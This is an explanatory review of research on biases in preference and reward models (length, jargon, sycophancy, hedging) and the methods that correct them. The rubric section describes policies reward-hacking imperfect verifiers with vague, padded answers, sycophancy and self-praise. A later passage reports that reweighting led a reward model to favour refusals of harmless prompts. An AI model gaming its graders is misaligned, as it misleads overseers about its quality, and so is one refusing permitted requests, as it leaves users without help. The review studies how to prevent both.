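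Two experienced researchers, who didn't know where each passage came from, marked 11.5 and 8.3 per cent of the 2026 uses as annoying, and almost none of those from 2019. They rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. In one of the most annoying kinds, the writer mentions a stronger claim only to say they aren't making it, for example by calling something a hypothesis and adding that it isn't a tested mechanism. Such a sentence looks careful, but readers can't tell whether the caution is warranted unless they know what the work established.

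Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for the source of the habit in preference data. After correcting for length, they found that an answer's odds of being chosen were 1.37 and 1.24 times as high if it contained the phrase in two datasets with human raters, and 1.09 times as high in the Tülu 3 data, where GPT-4o was the judge. The phrase made no difference in UltraFeedback. These comparisons don't isolate the phrase's effect, because the answers that contained it may have been better in other ways.

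The researchers also used four reward models to score 424 sentences from real papers with and without their "rather than" clauses. All four gave higher scores to the versions with the clause. A clause of the same length without a contrast produced between 54 and 70 per cent of the gain, so a large part of the gain came from adding text. The rest could come from the contrast or from the clause's content.

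In the best test of where the habit enters, preference training reduced it. Tülu 3 8B is an open model with a published version from each training stage. In papers written from 2026 abstracts, it used the phrase 0.44 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 after the final stage. Preference training therefore doesn't always produce the habit, even with data that mildly favours it. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from the data and objectives behind commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect. They propose that a rater comparing two short answers may reward one careful-sounding contrast but never sees how tedious a paper full of them is.

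### What comparisons leave out

A comparison can also miss a benefit that appears only over many questions. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that comparisons are therefore unreliable for training some kinds of reasoning, even with unlimited, error-free labels.

Suppose a model can either answer directly or check its work as it goes, and can't predict which questions need checking. The table gives the value of each approach on three equally common questions.

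| Question | Direct answer | Answer with checking | Rater prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.9 | Direct |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.9 | Direct |
| Third | 0.0 | 0.8 | Checking |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.6 | Direct, two to one |

The rater picks the better answer to all three questions. On the first two, checking only makes the answer longer, so the unchecked answer is slightly better. On the third, checking prevents a failure, so the checked answer is much better. But the labels record only which answer won, not by how much, so training on them favours answering without checking, which is the worse approach overall.

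Zhao and colleagues generalise this by comparing training to an election in which the questions are the voters and the candidates are the m strategies that the model learned in pretraining. Training only decides which strategy to use for which question, and there are far more questions than the model can tell apart. They prove that for any such model and any training method, there is an objective for which even perfect comparisons leave the tuned model worse than the best one available, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of m.

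The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't establish how often real tasks come close to it. A model that recognises which questions are hard could check its work only on those, and the conflict in the example would disappear. The theorem also doesn't predict a particular loss, because nobody knows how many separate strategies a language model has.

Inconsistent raters can also help, because how often they make mistakes can indicate how large a difference is. If raters in the example chose as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the direct answer would win about 52 per cent of comparisons on each of the first two questions and 31 per cent on the third, or 45 per cent overall, so training would favour checking. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real raters' inconsistency follows this formula so neatly. They also prove that a different version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's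 chance of winning is proportional to its value, can still lead to poor training.

They tested a related preference on 50 reasoning problems, mostly to see whether raters would discourage backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step to correct or reconsider it. For each problem they chose two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro to simulate a human rater. The simulated rater preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. Since both answers were correct, this was a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to read the solution. It would be a problem if training on such choices made the model stop backtracking on questions where it needs to. Developers could avoid this by showing raters only the final answer.

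The paper suggests several other solutions. Developers can tell raters to reward backtracking, if they already know it helps. They can ask raters to declare a tie unless one answer is much better, which would make checking win in the example above. The most general option is to collect some scores as well as comparisons, for instance by flagging very bad answers. In theory, a number of scores proportional to the square of log m is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, if the scores reflect what the developer wants.

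### Rubrics and how models game them

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. An LLM, called the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and reinforcement learning uses the weighted share as the reward. If gₖ is 1 when the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight, the reward is

R = (Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights) / Σ |wₖ|

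Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for listing warning signs and −2 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that advises emergency care, omits the warning signs and doesn't mention the drug scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Unlike a comparison, this score shows how much better one answer is than another. The rubric also directs the verifier to specific content, which should leave less room for tone and formatting to affect the score.

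In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), human experts preferred the tuned model's research plans to the original model's in 70 per cent of annotations. They judged that the tuned model's plans met 79.8 per cent of the rubric items, against 73.8 per cent for the original's, though they were lenient about items that a plan addressed imperfectly. The experts rated the plans on paper, and a plan that persuades an expert can still fail in the laboratory.

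*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers but had no influence on the training. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, though the panel can still make mistakes.

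Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had newly marked as met that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medical questions (%) | Science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, start to end of training | 39 → 65 | 63 → 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, range with no upward trend | 15 to 21 | 19 to 28 |

Part of the rise with GPT-4o-mini may come from a slowdown in real improvements. A policy probably makes its easiest real improvements first, so even a constant number of false credits would become a larger share of new credits. The results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, are better evidence of harm. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

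The verifiers' mistakes were mostly about content. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims that an answer implied but never stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A vague answer that touches on the right subjects can benefit from all three types.

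Running a panel of strong models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that uses only the policy. They give it the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed from the prompt. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It stopped shrinking roughly when training should have ended, a point that GPT-4o-mini's scores did not indicate.

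A better verifier doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Even after the model was tuned with the stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original, while strong LLM judges without the rubric preferred the original. The tuned model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Most of the gains were on criteria that check whether an answer mentions something, and these gains went with longer answers that made more claims.

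This is partly because every weight in these datasets was positive, although the reward formula allows penalties. Adding a claim could therefore earn points but never lose any, even if the claim was false. This made length useful to the policy again, although no criterion mentioned it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity, sycophancy and self-praise among the known exploits of rubric rewards.

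*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring answers on a random selection of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. Answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair. The method may make a rubric harder to game, but it can't penalise false claims if none of the criteria do.

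## Changing the preference data

Instead of replacing preference pairs with rubric rewards, a developer can change which pairs the model learns from. The formula for the weight on style shows two ways to lower it. Dropping pairs in which the more styled answer wins, or adding pairs in which it loses, reduces the chosen answers' lead on style and so lowers the numerator, V_q μ_s − C μ_q. Adding pairs that differ in style but not in quality raises the denominator, V_q V_s − C².

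### Filtering

Wang and colleagues report in *Patterning in Practice* that developers usually collect more preference pairs than they need, then use people and models to discard those that show an unwanted bias. One recent team started with 40 million pairs, more than most developers have, and selected 26 million. The reward models it trained on them scored highest on RM-Bench for resisting the influence of length and formatting.

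Cruder filters have worked poorly. Equalising the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers can teach a model to prefer short ones. Removing lists from a reward model's data didn't stop the policy from using more of them, and dropping the pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy in Olmo 3 had little effect. Filtering also can't add missing examples. If a dataset has no pairs in which a short correct answer was chosen over a long wrong one, filtering won't produce any.

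### Making the styled answer lose

Counterfactual augmentation adds pairs that the preference data lacks, in which only the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues started from Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to add it, for instance by filling the answer with jargon, and paired this rewrite with the original chosen answer, which remained the preferred one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, added 250 ordinary examples for structure and jargon, and fine-tuned their four reward models on the resulting data.

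Averaged over the five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table lists the change for each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward model picks it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
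|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Only jargon and vagueness clearly improved. Disagreement rose for structure and sycophancy, though by less than the margin of error. A rise was to be expected for these two, because the reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often. In this recipe, the response with the added feature is always the rejected one, so training can only lower the model's preference for that feature, whether or not it was too high to begin with. With enough such pairs, the reward model would penalise the feature.

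The recipe needs few resources, and average scores on RewardBench barely changed. Combining 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness also worked, lowering the preference for longer versions from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. This combination lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models, so the effect on a policy's writing is unknown.

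In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) applied the idea to length alone, on a much larger scale. They took 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had been preferred and used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variants. Some variants kept the content and changed the length, and others kept the length and made the content worse or different. They then used a reference reward model to compare each pair again with one answer shortened or lengthened. If more than half of these changes reversed the model's preference, they counted the pair as biased, which happened for 47 per cent of pairs. They trained new reward models on the reversed preferences, together with pairs in which an original answer was preferred to a degraded version of the same length.

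The original reward model agreed with 25 per cent of Chatbot Arena votes in which a clearly shorter answer had won, and the retrained one agreed with 49 per cent. The second figure is no better than chance, so the training removed the preference for length without replacing it with much else. Both models also scored close to 50 per cent on RewardBench. The method depends on the reference model judging content well once length is equal, and these scores give little reason to think a small model of that kind can.

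The tuned policies did better than one would expect from such a reward model. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19 per cent with the original reward model to 37 per cent with the retrained one, and their answers were little more than half as long. The retrained reward model may have been good enough to stop the policy from padding its answers, even though it couldn't distinguish good content from bad.

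### Two answers to the wrong question

Pairs that differ only in style require someone to confirm that the content is equally good. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), avoids this check by putting two answers under an unrelated question. In one example, the answers discuss the themes of a Renaissance comedy and the question is about two standards for serial cables. Neither answer addresses the question, so the pair should be labeled a tie however the answers differ, and nobody has to list the stylistic features in advance.

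Crome also adds pairs that differ in quality. For each prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists what a good answer needs, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one item at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the ties, with Δ as the difference between the two rewards, the loss is

−½ [log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)]

which is lowest when the two rewards are equal. Before training, a filter keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

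The table compares three reward models based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on UltraFeedback. RRM, an earlier method, adds answers from other prompts without targeting particular qualities.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
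| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |

The large gain on short correct answers is good evidence that Crome relies less on length. The losses in mathematics and precise instructions suggest that the quality pairs teach only what the language model lists and can rewrite convincingly. Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 types of edit that preserve a text's meaning, but trailed it by 31 points when code was appended.

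Most of the improvement seems to come from the quality pairs. Without any ties, these pairs accounted for more than three of the 5.4 points by which Crome beat RRM on RewardBench. A neural network could also satisfy the ties too easily, by checking whether an answer is relevant and giving every irrelevant one the same low reward. It could then still favour longer answers when comparing relevant ones.

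Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to label answers for DPO. Crome raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 52.4 to 59.9 per cent, but the answers became only 4 per cent shorter. The method needs many calls to a strong language model, and its results depend on that model's quality. With the weaker Gemma 3 27B, the RewardBench score was 85.2.

### Ties with random labels

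Moya and colleagues derived a remedy from their formula, which they call tie training. It adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in style, chooses the winner of each pair at random, and trains on them with the ordinary DPO loss.

Random labels cancel out on average, so ties add nothing to μ_q or μ_s. The two answers don't differ in quality, so ties add nothing to V_q or C either. They change only V_s. Let a be the share of ordinary pairs and T the average squared style difference in the ties. After dividing by a, the balance conditions for the two weights become

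V_q d_q + C d_s = (2/β) μ_q

C d_q + (V_s + T(1 − a)/a) d_s = (2/β) μ_s

The first equation is the same as without ties. The second has an extra term that penalizes any weight on style, positive or negative. Solving for d_s gives the old formula with the same numerator and a larger denominator, so the weight on style shrinks towards zero without crossing it. If style had been a proxy for quality, the weight on quality rises, whereas a general penalty on large weights would shrink both.

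When the style features are uncorrelated with one another and vary equally, the share of the style weight that survives is at most

aV_s / (aV_s + (1 − a)T)

If 75 per cent of the pairs are ordinary and the other 25 per cent are ties whose style differences are five times as large by this measure, the surviving share is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25), or 37.5 per cent. The share is this large only if style is unrelated to quality. If the two have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, it is 31 per cent.

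In the earlier example with a noise variance of 3, the same mix of pairs raises the weight on quality from 0.2w to 0.23w and cuts the weight on style from 0.4w to 0.14w, if the model's measure of quality is the same for both versions of an answer. The table shows the percentage of new pairs that each policy ranks correctly.

| Training | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
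|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 72 | 62 | 50 |
| With 25 per cent ties | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| No weight on style | 67 | 67 | 67 |

The ties cost two points as long as style still predicts quality and gain twelve if the relationship reverses.

In the hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues used far more ties, 70 per cent of the training mix. The ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal utility whose irrelevant attributes differed as much as possible.

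| Irrelevant attributes in the test | Ordinary DPO (%) | With ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated with utility, as in training | 92.25 | 92.40 |
| Unrelated to utility | 74.00 | 82.85 |
| Correlation reversed | 64.20 | 86.70 |

The tuned model does better with a reversed correlation than with none, which looks odd. The model may still give the irrelevant attributes a small weight, which could explain this. When those attributes consistently favor the worse hotel, they shrink the model's preference for the better one but rarely reverse it, whereas random variation in them sometimes changes a close decision.

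Ties also helped the small neural network with mixed-up features. With 25 per cent ties, its accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25 to about 70 per cent, and its accuracy on ordinary test pairs held steady. The benefit was small with few training pairs, because most of the error then came from the small sample.

### Choosing which ties to add

A training mix with 70 per cent ties has more than two ties for every ordinary pair. *Selective Tie Learning*, the October 2026 follow-up, asks which ties are worth the computation. Averaged over both possible labels, the gradient of the loss on one tie is

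(β/2) tanh(m/2) × d

where d is the style difference between the two versions and m is the gap between the rewards that the policy implies for them. If the policy is already indifferent, m is zero and the tie teaches it nothing. The larger the gap, the harder the tie pushes, up to a limit.

The developer can therefore run DPO on the ordinary pairs, compute m for every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps in either direction. The developer then trains a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. Moya and colleagues prove that, when only the gaps are known, choosing ties this way gives the largest expected first-order reduction in reliance on style. The proof assumes that style differences in the ties are normally distributed, with the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary pairs.

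They tested the procedure on two tasks with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties for each. One was the revised hotel task, in which a tie shows the same hotel with different irrelevant attributes. The other used real pairs from a safety dataset in which the safe answer always won. They inserted small blue diamond emojis into both answers, usually more into the safe one, and made ties by deleting the emojis from a safe answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

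| Ties added | Hotels, correlation reversed | Hotels, unrelated | Emojis, correlation reversed | Emojis, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1 | 92.9 | 68.4 | 81.3 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 75.5 | 84.0 |

Without ties, the model got 30.5 per cent of the reversed hotel pairs right. Moya and colleagues got almost the whole benefit on that task from a quarter of the ties by choosing those with the largest gaps. A method that needs more computation, estimating each tie's effect from gradients and the curvature of the loss, did about equally well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B, accuracy on reversed hotel pairs was 12.7 per cent without ties, 27.2 per cent with 500 random ties and 62.6 per cent with the 500 ties that had the largest gaps.

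The emoji task is the closest thing to a test on natural data, but the emojis were artificial, so the researchers knew that deleting them left an equally good answer. Using all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on ordinary emoji pairs from 96.1 to 92.6 per cent, because emojis predicted the label in those pairs. The hotel task showed no such drop.

The second run worked better when it started from scratch. When training instead continued from the biased model with all 2,000 ties, accuracy on reversed hotel pairs reached only 80.2 per cent. The continued model's average squared reward gap between two versions of the same hotel was 32.8, compared with 27.4 for the model trained without ties and 0.5 when the second run started from scratch. Continued training had made the model more accurate but no less sensitive to the irrelevant attributes, so a developer needs to measure that sensitivity directly.

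### Reweighting the pairs already there

Patterning keeps the original answers and changes how much each pair counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs, then sampled many slightly altered copies of its weights that still fitted the data well. They measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on RM-Bench across these copies. If copies that did well on a certain pair also tended to do well when the wrong answer was more elaborate, then giving that pair more weight should improve the reward model on such comparisons.

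Wang and colleagues used these measurements for all pairs to calculate the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should raise the loss where style favours the correct answer and lower it where style favours the wrong one. They then retrained on the reweighted data. About 5 per cent of pairs received a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

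The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench in per cent before and after reweighting, averaged over five runs.

| Prompts | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
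| Safety prompts that deserve an answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

Reliance on style disappeared for chat but did not change for code, where the bias had been large. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because the gain in the last column offset the loss in the first. The reward model favored elaborate answers less, but it was no better at detecting errors when the answers' styles matched. Its score on RewardBench 2 also fell by 1.4 points.

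The prompts in the last row sound dangerous but are harmless, so the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually shorter. Reweighting had the serious side effect of making the reward model prefer refusals to these prompts much more often, even in comparisons with matched styles. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which a short refusal was the rejected response, and confirmed this with a further experiment. Because every weight belongs to a particular pair, a developer can investigate a failure like this one.

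They then set a separate target for each of five kinds of prompt. The gain on cases where the wrong answer was more elaborate fell from 14.2 to 10.2 points, but overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points instead of falling. The loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure success, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on an unrelated test of style. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

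Sampling and measuring take computation, but the weights can be reused. Weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma also reduced the bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions, and partly reduced it in a Llama model. Length alone doesn't explain the weights, since their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. A simpler scheme that reweighted pairs by length overshot the target and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more.

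### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts without changing the answers or labels. The developer adds a sentence that requests the unwanted trait, such as an instruction to agree with whatever the user believes, and leaves it out after deployment. This is meant to teach the model to treat the trait as a response to the instruction instead of a general habit. The developer has to be able to name the trait to use this method.

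The case for adding an instruction to flatter is clearest in supervised fine-tuning, where a model that already flatters when told to learns little from flattering examples. DPO differs because it compares the policy with a frozen copy. If both receive the instruction, the implied rewards of the two answers in every pair start out equal, and the first training step favours the trait as strongly as it would without the instruction. For the instruction to help, the model would then have to learn to show the trait only when asked. If the frozen copy receives the original prompt instead, the policy starts with a preference for flattering answers and learns less from pairs in which flattery won.

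### Deciding that two answers are equally good

The hotel task has a formula for utility, so its ties are certain to be ties, or nearly so. For real answers, a person or model has to judge whether two are equally good. Kim and colleagues used a small classifier to check that a shortened answer had kept its meaning. Crome doesn't need this judgment for its ties, but it relies on a language model to define quality for its other pairs. If that model lists thoroughness as a quality for every prompt, those pairs may teach the reward model to favour length again.

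Small quality differences between tied answers do little harm to tie training. If the average squared quality difference in the ties were a tenth of that in ordinary pairs, and quality were unrelated to style, the weight on quality would fall by about 3 per cent in the mix with 75 per cent ordinary pairs. Larger differences do more harm. For example, if the shorter version of an answer has lost an important fact, a random label teaches the model that the fact doesn't matter.

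A developer can also be wrong to treat a feature as superficial. People strongly preferred structured answers in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, yet the augmented data trained the reward models to prefer answers without added structure. Training on those pairs as ties would have cut the weight on structure to 37.5 per cent or less of its original value in the example above, regardless of how much of that weight was justified.

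People could label the controlled pairs for features that readers may like, instead of leaving the labels to chance. If readers prefer the version with a list 60 per cent of the time, training on such pairs produces a reward difference of 0.4, which is enough to decide between otherwise equal responses but not to outweigh a serious mistake. About 400 independent votes would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. Each kind of prompt would need its own votes, because readers may want lists in recipes but not in letters of condolence.

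## Correcting the reward and the training objective

A developer can also leave the preference pairs unchanged and subtract a penalty for the unwanted feature from the reward, as the Rufus-Air team did for length during RLHF. Length is the most common target, partly because a program can measure it.

### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so the correction has to go into the loss. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed R-DPO, which, as Lamparth and colleagues explain, aims for the policy that would maximise the reward minus α times the answer's length. Solving for the reward as in ordinary DPO gives

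loss = −log sigmoid(u + α(|y_c| − |y_r|))

where u is the gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. If the longer answer won, the new term already explains part of the win, so the pair changes the policy less. If the shorter answer won, the pair changes it more.

With α at 0.005 and answers that differ by 100 tokens, a pair's starting weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38 if the longer answer won and rises to 0.62 if the shorter one did. With α at 0.02, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The developer therefore has to guess how much of the preference for longer answers in the labels is bias.

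SimPO, also from 2024, changes how length enters the implied reward. In DPO, that reward is a sum over tokens. If the policy makes every token 1 per cent more probable than the frozen reference model does, the log-ratio is about 4 for a 400-token answer and 1 for a 100-token answer. SimPO drops the reference model and uses a scaled average log-probability per token, (β/|y|) log π(y|x). Averaging stops long answers from accumulating reward in this way, but the policy can still learn a preference for length from the labels.

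Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, let training estimate the bias. The developer declares a feature, such as being at least 1.5 times as long as the other answer. Let Δδ be 1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(u + θ_k Δδ)

where θ_k is the bias of annotator k towards the feature. Training adjusts θ_k and the policy together. A simpler version gives all annotators the same θ, and it produced almost the same policies.

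Ferrara and colleagues compared these methods on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 people. The table shows each policy's mean answer length and what they call the held-out gap. The gap is how much better the policy's implied reward predicts new labels on pairs of answers that differ in length than on pairs that don't.

| Training | Qwen 0.5B, tokens | Gap | Llama 8B, tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
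| Before preference training | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO, which down-samples the log-ratios | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added. R-DPO removed 77 to 89 per cent, but Ferrara and colleagues take its negative gap to mean that the policy now prefers short answers. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because a policy that judged only quality would also predict the labels less well on pairs that differ in length if the labels favour long answers. Nobody knows the right length for these answers, so the results don't show which method came closest to it.

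A second test had a known correct result. Simulated annotators favoured answers signed with women's names, which the starting policy used half the time. DPO raised the share to 96 per cent on the smaller model, and BA-DPO held it to 55 per cent.

Even with unlimited votes, BA-DPO can't determine how large the shared bias is. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes can be used to estimate how annotators differ from one another, but that raising everyone's bias by c and lowering the feature's true value by c doesn't change the probability of any vote. Moving c from the bias into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of giving an answer with the feature by exp(c/β), which is about seven when c is 0.2 and β is 0.1. By default, training starts from zero bias and the original policy, and tends to attribute the shared preference to bias. If readers have good reasons to like the feature, this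 default removes too much of the preference for it.

### Splitting or recalibrating the reward

When there is a separate reward model, a developer can try to isolate length inside it. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs:

score during training = r_quality + r_length

Training fits the sum of r_length and r_quality to the preference labels. It also pushes r_length to correlate with length and discourages r_quality from doing so. The developer then discards r_length and trains the policy on r_quality alone.

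ODIN brought the correlation between r_quality and length close to zero, and its policies outscored ordinary ones at the same answer length. Lamparth and colleagues review two later re-implementations, neither of which showed an advantage. In one, the ODIN policy won 28 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31 per cent, but its answers were shorter, at 206 tokens against 261. In the other, the policy did worse than before training, so the re-implementation may have failed.

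A variant called ALBM keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. This makes sense if some questions call for long answers. In a single run, an LLM judge preferred its policy to the ordinary one by 37 to 28 per cent.

Huang and colleagues (2025) correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They fit a smooth curve f that gives the average reward at each length, then subtract it:

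r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − γ f(|y|)

Suppose answers of about 300 tokens have an average reward of 2.0 and answers of about 100 tokens average 1.2. With γ at 1, a long answer with a reward of 2.3 has a corrected reward of 0.3, and a short one with 1.6 has 0.4, so the short answer now scores higher.

The method assumes that length is unrelated to true quality. If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes that difference in quality and the correction removes it. In the original tests, the correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained with DPO on the corrected rewards gained 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate.

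### Removing a direction from the reward model

Some features are harder to count than tokens. Fein and colleagues find them in the reward model's internal activations instead. For hedging, they take pairs of answers that differ only in an opening admission of uncertainty. They average the model's last hidden state h over each group and subtract:

p = (mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it), scaled to length 1

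They then remove this direction from the hidden state of any new answer:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

When α is 1, the correction removes the entire component of h along p. If the final layer computes the reward as w · h plus a constant, the correction lowers the reward by α(p · h)(w · p). It therefore acts like a penalty on the feature, except that the amount of the feature in an answer is measured from the reward model's own representation. If the model had penalised the feature, the correction can raise the reward instead.

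In the test on school maths, removing a length direction narrowed the gap between ordinary and padded correct answers, whether the reward model had favoured padding or penalised it. After the hedging direction was removed, a reward model that had ranked the answers correctly still scored the direct version higher, but one that had ranked them wrongly now scored the hedged version higher. The correction seems to have removed a general penalty for hedging while keeping some information about whether the answer was right.

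The right strength of correction varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues appended a label of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well a reward model's preferred label tracked the correctness of its chosen answer.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
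| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

These are rank correlations, so higher is better. Fully removing the confidence direction doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two, presumably because the direction also carried useful information in those two models.

The method did not work on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. In these models, the direction for agreeing with the user overlaps with directions that signal a good answer.

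Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent with the length correction and stayed at 70.1 with the hedging correction. Fein and colleagues call both results non-inferior, but in that test they allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The small measured changes are more reassuring than the test result. Fein and colleagues used the corrected reward models for best-of-N sampling and didn't train a policy on them.

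### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

A correction can remove one bias from the reward and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution when the policy also shifts towards another spurious feature. They demonstrated it with a standard length penalty,

r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four runs at each λ value (0, 4 and 8). The policies were then tested on separate questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On TriviaQA, the policy had to write an answer and state how likely it was to be correct.

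| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

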